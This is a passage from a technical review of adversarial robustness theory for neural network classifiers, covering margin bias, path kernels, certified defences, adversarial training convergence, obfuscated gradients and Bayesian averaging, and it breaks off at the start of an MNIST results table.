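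Which network needs smaller parameters also changes at p = 2. Suppose each class has five clusters and the network must output ±1 at their exact centres. With one neuron per cluster, the total parameter magnitude is 10 for any p. With one averaged neuron per class, it is 2 × 5^(p/2), which is 4.5 for ReLU (p = 1) and 22.4 for p = 3. Margin maximisation therefore favours the fragile, averaged network when p is below 2 and the robust network, with one neuron per cluster, when p is above 2. The bias towards small parameters is the same in both cases, but the activation determines which network needs smaller ones.

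In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow reaches these two classifiers, but did not prove it. They proved results about the early phase of training on the exact cluster centres, and tested the conjecture on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Networks with 2,000 neurons ended close to the averaged classifier for p = 1 and close to the one with separate clusters for p = 3.

Min and Vidal (2025) proved the robust half of the conjecture for every p above 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. Gradient flow on the ordinary training data converges to a classifier that resists attacks of length up to nearly 0.71. No classifier can do better, because an attacker using length 0.71 can make any classifier misclassify a share of inputs at least as large as the smaller class's share. The theorem assumes the squared loss, the same number of examples from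 every cluster, sufficiently small noise, and small initial weights that are balanced between the two layers.

The universal claim is therefore false, even when limited to accurate nonlinear networks trained in the ordinary way. The linear classifier trained on two opposite points was already a counterexample, but one could dismiss it because its data were so simple. On perpendicular clusters, the ReLU network is provably fragile and a network with a different activation is provably robust, so neither gradient descent nor the data alone determines the outcome. For these data, the claim still holds if it is restricted to two-layer ReLU networks.

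The robust activation suits perpendicular clusters particularly well, and its designers chose it for such data. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that a deeper ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all remained fragile, while a network using the robust activation with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness.

The evidence is weaker on real images. Min and Vidal trained networks of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and those with larger p withstood a multi-step ℓ∞ attack better and had slightly higher accuracy on unperturbed images. The neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. A larger p flattens the response wherever it is small, which can hinder a gradient attack without removing the harmful perturbations, so the failed attacks do not prove that the networks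 are robust.

### Is every trained model a kernel machine?

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, whose output is a weighted sum of a kernel's values between the new input and the training inputs. If theorems about the NTK show that kernel machines are fragile, his argument might extend them to every gradient-trained model, which would prove the universal claim.

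Domingos's argument starts from the equation for the rate of change of a prediction, which holds for any differentiable parametric model under gradient flow. Let ℓ′_i(t) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at example i, which for the squared loss is f_t(x_i) − y_i. Integrating the equation up to time T gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − (1/n) Σ_i ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_i) ℓ′_i(t) dt,

where K_t is the tangent kernel at time t. The path kernel is the tangent kernel added up over training,

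P(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x′) dt.

The trained model is then f_0(x) + Σ_i a_i(x) P(x, x_i). Each coefficient a_i(x) is −1/n times the average of ℓ′_i(t) over the training path, weighted by K_t(x, x_i).

The result is only approximate for real gradient descent, which moves in finite steps. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) presents an exact version. During one step the parameters move along a straight line, so the change in the output at x is the integral, along that line, of the parameter gradient at x times the movement. Bell's kernel includes this integral, while the earlier version uses only the gradient at the start of the step. In a test on 100 inputs, the kernel's predictions agreed extremely closely with the network's.

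The path kernel formula holds for every model trained by gradient descent, whether robust or fragile, so it cannot by itself prove that any of them is fragile. The constant model f(x; θ) = θ has a tangent kernel of 1 everywhere, so its path kernel is the constant T, yet no perturbation of x changes its output. On perpendicular clusters, the fragile ReLU network and the robust network with p = 3 both have path kernels.

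The NTK theorems depend on properties that a path kernel need not have. Hou and colleagues, for instance, use the exact smoothness of the ReLU NTK, which is known before training and does not depend on the labels. A path kernel depends on the weights throughout training, and through them on the labels. A small example is the model f(x) = v(w·x), where both the number v and the vector w are trainable. Its tangent kernel is

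K_t(x, x′) = v² x·x′ + (w·x)(w·x′).

When w starts small, it turns towards a direction that the labels determine. Under the second term, inputs then count as similar if they have similar components in that direction, so different labels would produce a different kernel. An attacker also has to follow the whole training run before he can compute the kernel, which removes the main practical advantage of the NTK formula.

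Another difficulty is that the coefficients a_i(x) vary with x. In an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed numbers, so the function's norm under the kernel limits how quickly it can change. Here the input gradient contains the derivatives of the coefficients as well as those of the kernel. The trained function need not be the minimum-norm interpolant for P, or even have a finite norm under P, so theorems about that interpolant do not apply.

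### Feature learning at infinite width

The theorems based on implicit bias are better suited to infinite width, since their bounds do not depend on the number of neurons. When Vardi and colleagues trained networks on as many examples as there were input dimensions, the perturbation needed to break them was almost the same size at every width from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

Frei and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Chizat and Bach about infinitely wide two-layer networks whose features change during training. With the logistic or exponential loss, gradient flow on these networks is biased towards functions that attain the margin with the smallest variation norm. A function's variation norm is the smallest total penalty among all networks that compute it, including infinitely wide ones. The penalty is summed over neurons, as in the table above.

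If training does converge to such a function, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies to it on their nearly perpendicular data, so an infinitely wide ReLU network is still vulnerable there even when its features move. Among the networks that attain the margin with the smallest norm, some are finite, and every other one computes an average of these finite networks or a limit of such averages. Each finite network satisfies the KKT conditions, so adding the same perturbation z to a positive training input lowers its output from 1 to −1 or below. Averages and limits preserve this inequality, and the same reasoning works for negative inputs.

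For n perpendicular unit-length inputs, with equal numbers of each label and no offsets, the smallest-norm ReLU function has one averaged neuron per class, and its decision boundary is 1/√n from each training input. In the kernel regime, the distance for the mirrored infinitely wide network is about 2/√n, so feature learning roughly halves the robustness of a ReLU network on these data.

With Min and Vidal's activation and p above 2, the function with the smallest weight norm has one neuron direction per training input at any width, including infinite width, and its boundary is 0.71 from the training inputs. If a neuron's weight vector has length 1, the squares of its components along the perpendicular inputs add up to at most 1. Their p-th powers add up to less than 1 unless the neuron points exactly at one input, so a neuron shared between inputs always produces less output for the same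 weight norm. Min and Vidal's proof concerns finite networks and the squared loss, so it does not establish whether gradient flow converges to this function at infinite width.

Chizat and Bach's result is about ordinary training, while some other mean-field work studies adversarial training. Their result also applies only in the limit where training time goes to infinity. The infinite-width limits of Yang and Hu, including the maximal-update limit, keep the training time fixed as the width grows, and a network that stops training early may be far from the maximum-margin function.

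Depth is a further obstacle, and Vardi and colleagues list deeper ReLU networks as an open problem in their published discussion. Gradient flow on deep ReLU networks without offsets also tends towards KKT points, but each layer's weights depend on features that other layers have learned, so they are no longer simple combinations of the training inputs.

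## Gradient-trained models that are provably robust

Ordinary training can produce robust models on convenient data, such as perpendicular clusters or smooth functions in few dimensions. Defences against perturbations work on more varied data, but each lowers accuracy, requires more computation or gives a weaker guarantee.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier h into one with a certificate, which guarantees that the label for an input x stays the same under any perturbation smaller than a certain radius. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of x, many times, and returns the label that h gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the exact radius in 2019.

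Suppose h gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. An attacker moves x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The certificate has to hold for the worst possible h, the one whose answers change most under this shift. Points far along δ gain the most probability, so in the worst case h answers A on a half-space that ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. If Φ is the distribution function of a standard Gaussian, the probability of A falls to

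Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of another label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries between 0 and 1, so the noise has a typical length of 28, about 43 times the certified radius. The classifier has to recognise very noisy images to be protected against much smaller changes. In the ℓ∞ norm, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only about 3/255 per entry.

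The certificate is also statistical, because p_A has to be estimated by sampling. Even if h gives label A to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the trainer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993. The certified radius is therefore at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 here, and each certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network.

Smoothing removes isolated errors, such as the narrow error regions around noisy training points, because noisy copies of an input rarely land in them. It does not make a fragile linear model more robust. For such a model, p_A is Φ(|f(x)| / (σ‖w‖₂)), so the formula gives R = |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, the distance from x to the decision boundary, whatever the noise level.

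Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet photographs against ℓ2 perturbations shorter than 0.5. That length is less than 1% of the typical distance between two such photographs, so the certificate covers only very small perturbations.

### Certificates from limited slopes

A bound on a model's Lipschitz constant can certify robustness without sampling. If the model's output f(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/L can change the output's sign. This is a proof rather than a first-order estimate because L bounds the slope everywhere, not only at x.

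The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU layer contributes at most 1, and a weight matrix contributes the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For ten matrices with a factor of 3 each, the product is 59,049, even if no input is stretched fully by all ten. Lipschitz-bounded networks keep the product small by forcing every matrix to have a factor of at most 1 throughout training. The radius at x is then |f(x)|, so the trainer tries to make the outputs large. But the network has to separate the classes without steep slopes, as Yang and colleagues' distance function does, and gradient descent may not find such a function.

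Hou and colleagues mention interval bound propagation as a scalable alternative. It computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value when every input entry can move within its allowed range, and trains the network to be right even at the worst end of the output interval. The intervals don't account for how neurons vary together, so they can be much too wide.

For the kernel defence in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, with a feature budget of δ, the worst loss at x is exactly

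(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the kernel norm. The resulting training problem is convex. Its authors solve it by repeated ridge regression rather than gradient descent, but convexity means that gradient descent with suitable steps would approach the same minimum.

With the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), moving x by a small distance r moves its representation by about r√(2γ), while with the exponential kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖) it moves by about √(2γr). Halving δ therefore halves the protected distance for the Gaussian kernel but quarters it for the exponential kernel, which has the same kink as the ReLU NTK. (The published table of these conversions appears to have δ where δ² belongs, which makes the stated budgets too large when δ is small.)

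### Training against an attacker

Written as an optimisation problem, adversarial training is

min over θ of (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i).

In practice, adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum, then takes a gradient step on the parameters while treating the attacked inputs as fixed data. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) illustrates the loss of accuracy with the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary training reached 95% accuracy on clean images, while adversarial training reached 46% on images attacked by PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% at the same budget against a standard set of stronger attacks. The 46% and 74% figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them.

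Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training converges for wide networks. The inner attack can be any algorithm, even a discontinuous one, so the usual theory of smooth losses does not apply. They instead treat training as a repeated game in which the attacker's choices at each step define a loss for the trainer. Near its starting weights, a wide network is almost linear in its parameters, so each of these losses is almost convex. For convex losses, gradient descent guarantees that the trainer's average loss over all steps is nearly as low as the average loss of any fixed set of nearby weights. If some nearby weights are robust, their loss is low whatever the attacker does. The trainer's average loss is then low too, so the network must have had a low loss under attack at some step.

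This guarantee covers only the attack used in training, so a network trained against PGD resists PGD on its training inputs, but other attacks may still break it. For deep ReLU networks, the theorem also needs a step that moves the weights back whenever they leave a ball around their initial values. The required width grows like R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where R sets the size of the ball, H is the number of trained layers and ε here is the allowed excess loss. With five trained layers, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the width is about 10¹⁸ neurons per layer, ignoring constants.

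Gao and colleagues prove that the final loss is small if the kernel's function space contains a robust classifier. For one activation, the squared ReLU, they prove this without that condition, but the width is exponential in the input dimension d. They also prove that robust fitting requires more capacity, measured by VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. A VC dimension of order n log n is enough to fit any labels on n separated points, but fitting them robustly requires order nd, the same quantity as in the law of robustness.

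Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the exponential width with a polynomial one for two-layer ReLU networks, provided that the training inputs are well separated. All inputs have length 1, any two are at least s apart, even if they share a label, and the attacker's budget is r. They construct a robust function

f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x),

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is a perturbed copy of x_i and close to 0 when x comes from another training input. For a perturbed copy of x_i, the inner product is at least 1 − r²/2. For a perturbed copy of any other input, it is at most 1 − (s − r)²/2. The polynomial has to switch within the gap between these values, which is s(s − 2r)/2.

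A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more neurons to represent. The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/ε)^(1/γ), where γ is at most s(s − 2r) and s is the distance between the closest pair of inputs. For random inputs, s is about 1.22, so with r = 0.05 the exponent 1/γ is about 0.7. If s is only 0.3, the exponent is about 17, and with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 10⁶⁷. This theorem, too, is about training inputs.

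### The best possible robust error

Li and Telgarsky proved that a two-layer ReLU network, trained adversarially on enough examples, comes as close as desired to the lowest robust loss that any function can achieve on new inputs. The result holds for any distribution of inputs in the unit ball, even with noisy labels, and for perturbations of constant size. If a robust classifier exists for the data, gradient descent can therefore find one nearly as good, which contradicts the universal claim for a wide range of data.

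The theorem assumes an ideal attacker that finds the worst perturbation at every training step. No known efficient algorithm does this for networks, and Li and Telgarsky leave open whether training with PGD would be enough. Training also has to stop early, while the weights are still close to their initial values.

The bound gets worse as the network widens, because a wider network gives the attacker more ways to exploit the difference between training and test data. In the version where the error tends to its optimum, the width is √n, so the result does not cover infinite width with a fixed dataset. Ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming the simplest target function, the stated conditions for getting within about 0.1 of the optimal loss require at least 10⁸ neurons and, with perturbations of length 0.1, about 10⁹ training examples.

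A low robust loss does not always mean a low robust error. Suppose the inputs +1 and −1 are each labelled by their sign, and the attacker can turn either into the other. Always predicting +1 gives a robust error of one half, which is optimal. A model that outputs a tiny positive number at +1 and a tiny negative one at −1 has almost the same robust logistic loss as the best model, but the attacker can make it wrong every time. Li and Telgarsky show that moving the threshold between the two predictions fixes this. With the best threshold, a model whose robust logistic loss is within 0.0001 of the optimum has a robust error within 1.2 percentage points of its optimum.

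### Robust and fragile networks near the same start

These results seem to clash with *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, which proves that one gradient step breaks every two-layer ReLU network close enough to an ordinary random initialization. In that paper, Wang and colleagues reply that Gao and colleagues merely assume a robust classifier exists, and that the new theorem may suggest this assumption is false. They add that convergence to the best nearby network is little use if that network is fragile, and that Gao and colleagues bound the robust error only on training data.

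Wang and colleagues' networks fail on training inputs as well as test inputs, so the distinction between the two cannot settle the question. Their result on robust error holds for any distribution on the sphere, including one that picks a training input at random.

The assumption holds for many kernels when the attacker's regions around inputs with different labels do not touch, as Gao and colleagues require. Some continuous function then labels every region correctly, and many kernels are universal, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This argument does not establish how large the approximating function's kernel norm is, and therefore how far the weights have to move.

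The perturbation budget, the data and the width do not explain the conflict either. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeds with budgets on the scale of 1/√d, and the robust networks can withstand budgets well above that. The attack also works on well-separated data. For large d, the polynomial width that Zhang and colleagues need is within the range that Wang and colleagues cover.

The explanation is the random start. Wang and colleagues let each neuron move by at most C0/√m, with C0 constant, which is too little to outweigh the starting input gradient in high dimensions. The three convergence results all weaken or remove the starting function:

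| Result | What happens to the random start | C0 after converting to Wang and colleagues' units |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stays at full size | Constant |
| Gao and colleagues, two layers | Paired neurons cancel it | About R, which can grow with d and the data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Output weights shrink like m^(−1/3) | Up to order m^(1/3) |
| Li and Telgarsky, width √n | Output shrinks like m^(−1/3) | Up to order m^(1/3) |

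In the setup used by Zhang and colleagues, the hidden weights start with variance 1/m, and each neuron can move by up to R/m^(2/3). Multiplying the hidden weights by √m gives standard Gaussian weights and a movement of up to R/m^(1/6), which corresponds to C0 = R m^(1/3). As the network widens, the weights still barely move relative to their size, but the learned function is about m^(1/3) times larger than the random one. Zhang and colleagues say their proof needs the output weights to shrink as some power of the width.

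Wang and colleagues call the paired neurons in Gao and colleagues' network a "potentially unimportant" difference, but Wang and colleagues' proof fails when neurons are paired, just as it does under mirrored initialisation. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) reach a related conclusion in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*. For quadratic target functions in high dimensions, they find that lazy training can worsen robustness because the random initialisation has the wrong scale.

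From an ordinary initialization, a network can become robust only if training moves its weights far enough. To withstand a perturbation of length r, its output must be at least about r times the length of its gradient, or training must cancel most of that gradient. For a fixed r, either one requires C0 to grow roughly like √d, as the gradient's length at initialization does.

### What long training does to wide networks

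Robust overfitting is a common problem in adversarial training: after some point, more training makes the network less robust on new inputs. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, explain it with an exact formula for infinitely wide networks. Their attacker follows gradient flow on the input for a fixed time, and a strength setting replaces the usual hard limit on the perturbation. For the squared loss, the trained network, averaged over random starts, is

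f_t(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−K Ξ_t)) y.

This is the formula for ordinary training, except that the matrix Ξ_t has replaced the number t/n. Ξ_t is diagonal, and its entry for example i is

(1/n) ∫₀ᵗ exp(κ_i a_i(τ)) dτ,

where κ_i is the squared length of the untrained network's input gradient at x_i, and a_i(τ) is the strength of the attack at time τ. The attack multiplies the error on example i by exp(κ_i a_i), so the network learns from that example faster by the same factor. If the attack doubles the error, an hour of training counts as two for that example.

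After long enough training, every entry of Ξ_t is large and the exponential term vanishes. The network becomes the minimum-norm interpolant, just as it would without adversarial training. Fu and Wang call this degeneration. Stopping early preserves whatever adversarial training contributed. Their derivation assumes small perturbations and a smooth activation.

In fully connected networks, κ_i depends only on the length of x_i. The formula therefore implies that if all inputs have the same length and the attacks are equally strong, adversarial training speeds up learning equally on every example and passes through the same functions as ordinary training, only sooner. In this limit, adversarial training can help only by treating examples unequally. This is probably because the proof also sends the input dimension to infinity, so the attack follows the random starting gradient and, unlike practical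 attacks, does not respond to what the network has learned.

Fu and Wang used the formula to build a defence called Adv-NTK, which treats the diagonal entries of Ξ_t as free parameters and tunes them by gradient descent on adversarially perturbed validation images. They tested it with 12,000 training images from CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under PGD attacks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Always predicting the same class would score 10%.

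| Architecture | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK | Finite width, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 2.8% | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 4.7% | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.0% | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 1.3% | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| 10 convolutional layers | 3.5% | 13.1% | 10.0% |

A fixed kernel can therefore gain some robustness from adversarial tuning, although the best model in the table still misclassifies about three quarters of the attacked images. The accuracies in the table are measured and come without certificates.

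### Removing mixtures from learned features

Outside the kernel regime, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that adversarial training can make ReLU networks robust on the same data where ordinary training leaves them fragile. They attribute the fragility partly to "small dense mixtures" that build up in the hidden weights during ordinary training. Each neuron learns a useful feature but also picks up small amounts of many others. An attacker can exploit these by changing many features slightly, as in the attack on perpendicular inputs. Adversarial training removes the mixtures, which they call purifying the features.

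The theorem shows that ordinary training gives a network that is fragile at a certain perturbation radius, while adversarial training gives one that no perturbation of that size can break. The attack used in adversarial training can be a single gradient step, although one step has not been enough in some experiments. The proof assumes synthetic data in which each input is a sparse combination of hidden patterns.

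Allen-Zhu and Li also claim that no training algorithm can make the neural tangent kernel of the same network robust to perturbations of this radius. This is compatible with the existence result for universal kernels if the robust function has a very large kernel norm. Gao and colleagues expect such norms in high dimensions, and their bounds grow exponentially with d. Where the claim applies, a network has to learn features to become robust at a practical size.

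### Depth, width and shortcuts

Some networks are hard to train adversarially. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki study this difficulty in deep networks whose weights are still close to their random initial values. Their mean field theory tracks the typical size of signals and gradients from layer to layer, and differs from the mean-field scaling that gives a feature-learning limit. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss for the largest change in output that an attacker can cause, and make no assumptions about the data.

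For a network of L layers, Kumano and colleagues bound this penalty by a multiple of ε ω^(L/2), where ω is the factor by which each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient. In a ReLU network without shortcuts, ω is half the variance of the weights after scaling by the width. Ordinary training works in deep networks if ω starts close to 1. Adversarial training shrinks the weights to reduce the penalty, so ω falls below 1. With ω = 0.95 and 100 layers, the mean squared gradient shrinks to 0.6% of its original size by the time it reaches the first layer, and training stalls. Shortcuts add a layer's input to its output, which makes ω equal to 1 plus a positive term, so it cannot fall below 1. Kumano and colleagues conclude that deep, narrow networks generally cannot be trained adversarially without shortcuts but can be with them. This may be why the ten-layer networks in Fu and Wang's experiments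 scored exactly 10% after adversarial training.

Width also helps preserve a network's capacity, which Kumano and colleagues measure with a norm that reflects how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. After training time t, the capacity of a network of width N and depth L scales as L − tL²/N. Extra depth raises the initial capacity but makes it fall faster. Doubling the width halves the rate of loss, and the predicted loss disappears in the limit of infinite width if depth and training time are fixed. The theory covers only the early stages of training, but in their experiments width also had a large effect on robustness after full training.

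## When perturbations exist but gradients do not find them

A certificate rules out every attack within its budget, but a failed gradient attack shows only that one search failed. Rescaling a network's outputs can make such a search fail without making the network more robust. Suppose a network separates two classes, and its output for the correct class exceeds the other output by 10. Multiplying both outputs by 20 changes no predicted labels, so the robust error stays the same. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is proportional to 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the gap between the outputs. For g = 200, this factor is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

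Ordinary training can have the same effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in convolutional networks trained on voting data. Because of limited numerical precision, the networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. An attack with a different loss avoided this problem.

### Defences that hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from one machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that these defences withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, wrong or of little use to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partially.

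The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how gradients become obfuscated. Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Randomised defences produce a different gradient on every run. Defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as its input can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks for all of these. Against rounding, for instance, the attacker runs the real model but replaces the rounding step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient.

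Nicholas Carlini explains in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that gradient descent is the standard test because, if it can train a model, it can also attack it. Conventional software has no equivalent, so people find its bugs one at a time. Yet evaluations of defences still go wrong. Carlini took a recently published defence with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ran its designers' own attack, which raised the accuracy to 100% on a subset of the images. He then reversed the sign of the attack step, and accuracy fell to 5%. He also showed that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020, levelled off over the following four years.

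Later reviews describe the same pattern. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), one group of researchers tested thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and found that adapted attacks could break all of them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, treats hidden gradients as an unsolved problem. One of its examples is a family of defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image before classifying it. Their software computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, which misdirected the attacks.

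*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One hid its gradients and was vulnerable to adapted attacks, but two others, which produced highly realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy. The attack that used true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest against these two, so their gradients were probably informative.

According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of hidden gradients is that attacks succeed without access to the model but fail with it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the five signs researchers usually check do not cover every case, so a model that shows none of them may still have hidden gradients.

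### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with rewards. For each training image, the network picks a label at random, half the time from its own output probabilities and half the time uniformly from all labels, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct. Under the objective they state, a correct pick leads to the same parameter update as ordinary supervised training, and a wrong pick leads to none. Gradients still train these models, so the universal claim covers them. The main difference from supervised training is that images are skipped at random, more often when the network gives the correct label a low probability. With ten classes, an image whose correct label has probability 0.9 is used in half of the passes, and one whose correct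 label has probability 0.1 is used in a tenth.

In the main result, the accuracy of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 PGD attack rose from 5% to 56%. The table shows its accuracy under this and other attacks.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
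| ℓ2 PGD, budget 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Square Attack (random search, no gradients) | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Examples made against the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

These figures show that the network trained by reinforcement alone is not robust. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.5, half the ℓ2 budget of 7. Since the ℓ∞ attack left only 4.2% accuracy, the true robust accuracy for the ℓ2 budget is at most 4.2%, not the 56% left by the ℓ2 attack, which missed these smaller perturbations.

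The ℓ∞ attack also follows gradients, but uses only their signs. Reinforcement learning therefore made the network hard to attack with one version of PGD, but not with all gradient-based attacks. Zou and colleagues measured the ℓ2 attack's gradients to see why it did poorly. Gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the supervised network, and were about a sixth as long as that network's. They prove that short, inconsistent gradients limit an attack's progress along its own path, but the proof does not cover attacks that take other paths. They agree that the adversarial examples still exist after reinforcement learning.

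The ℓ2 attack may also be weak against other networks. An undefended ResNet-18, a deeper standard network, kept 46% accuracy under this attack, while an adversarially trained version kept only 28%. Zou and colleagues attribute the 46% to the architecture, but a weak attack would explain both numbers more simply.

The combination with adversarial training looks more promising. Square Attack uses no gradients, so hidden gradients do not easily explain the improvement from 19.6% to 32.4%. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, since reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the data and supervised learning for 100. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, the advantage was small and disappeared under one of the attacks.

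### Averaging over infinitely many networks

A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over its weights, the prior, and uses the training data to update it to a posterior distribution. Its prediction is the average output of networks with weights drawn from the posterior. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) described such models as "provably immune to gradient-based adversarial attacks" in a large-data limit.

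Averaging can help with the fragility that random Gaussian starting weights gave the linear model trained on two opposite points. With the same Gaussian distribution as the prior, each model drawn from the posterior is just as fragile, because its weights keep a random component that the data do not determine. These components cancel in the average over all models, which puts the decision boundary √d from the input. For d = 10,000, averaging increases this distance from 1 to 100. With only 50 models, the components cancel incompletely and the distance is about 7. The robustness of the full average is real, because no perturbation shorter than the input changes its answer.

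Carbone and colleagues proved that the gradients of infinitely wide networks could cancel in such an average. If one network computes the true function exactly on the surface that contains the data, there is another that also does so but has the opposite gradient perpendicular to the surface. The posterior might still give the two networks different weights, so the cancellation remained a conjecture.

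Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved it under stronger assumptions. The weights have independent Gaussian priors, the posterior is exact, the width is infinite, and all the data lie in a linear subspace M, a flat surface through the origin. With Gaussian label noise of variance σ², the average prediction is

k(x, X) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

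where k is the covariance kernel of the random networks. For fully connected networks the proof has four steps:

- The kernel k(x, x′) depends only on x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′.
- Its gradient with respect to x is therefore a combination of x and x′.
- The gradient of the average prediction at x is then a combination of x and the training inputs.
- If all of these lie in M, so does the gradient, and its component perpendicular to M is zero.

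This holds for any number of training examples, and Bortolussi and colleagues extend it to classification. The individual networks in the average still have perpendicular gradients.

The same steps work for the NTK of a fully connected network, which depends on the same three inner products. An infinitely wide network with a mirrored start therefore has no perpendicular gradient at points in M, even without Bayesian averaging. With an ordinary start in the kernel regime, training does not change the perpendicular part of the random starting gradient. Averaging helps because it removes this part.

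The formula for the Bayesian average also shows that all perpendicular directions are equally effective for an attacker, so the zero gradient does not hide an especially dangerous one. Moving x by a vector v perpendicular to M leaves x·x_i unchanged for every training input x_i and adds ‖v‖² to x·x. The effect therefore depends only on the length of v.

The theorem does not exclude attacks that stay within M, such as the attack on perpendicular inputs in the kernel regime, which combines training inputs. The images in MNIST together span most of the 784 dimensions, so the smallest subspace that contains them all has few perpendicular directions, mainly pixels that are always black. To rule out attacks within M, the model would have to be accurate throughout M, including regions far from any real image. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces,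 which the data may fill better, but they do not prove it.

### Finite networks and approximate posteriors

Real Bayesian networks have finite width, and nobody can compute their posterior exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Variational inference needs less compute and fits a simpler distribution, but it tends to underestimate the spread of the weights, so the networks it averages are too alike for their gradients to cancel well.

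Bortolussi and colleagues first tested the theorem on data along a line in the plane. With 512 neurons, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for Bayesian networks, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for a network trained by stochastic gradient descent. They then attacked networks of the same width on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.1, averaging gradients over 50 posterior samples.

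| Training on MNIST | Accuracy | Share of images on which PGD failed |
|---|---|---|
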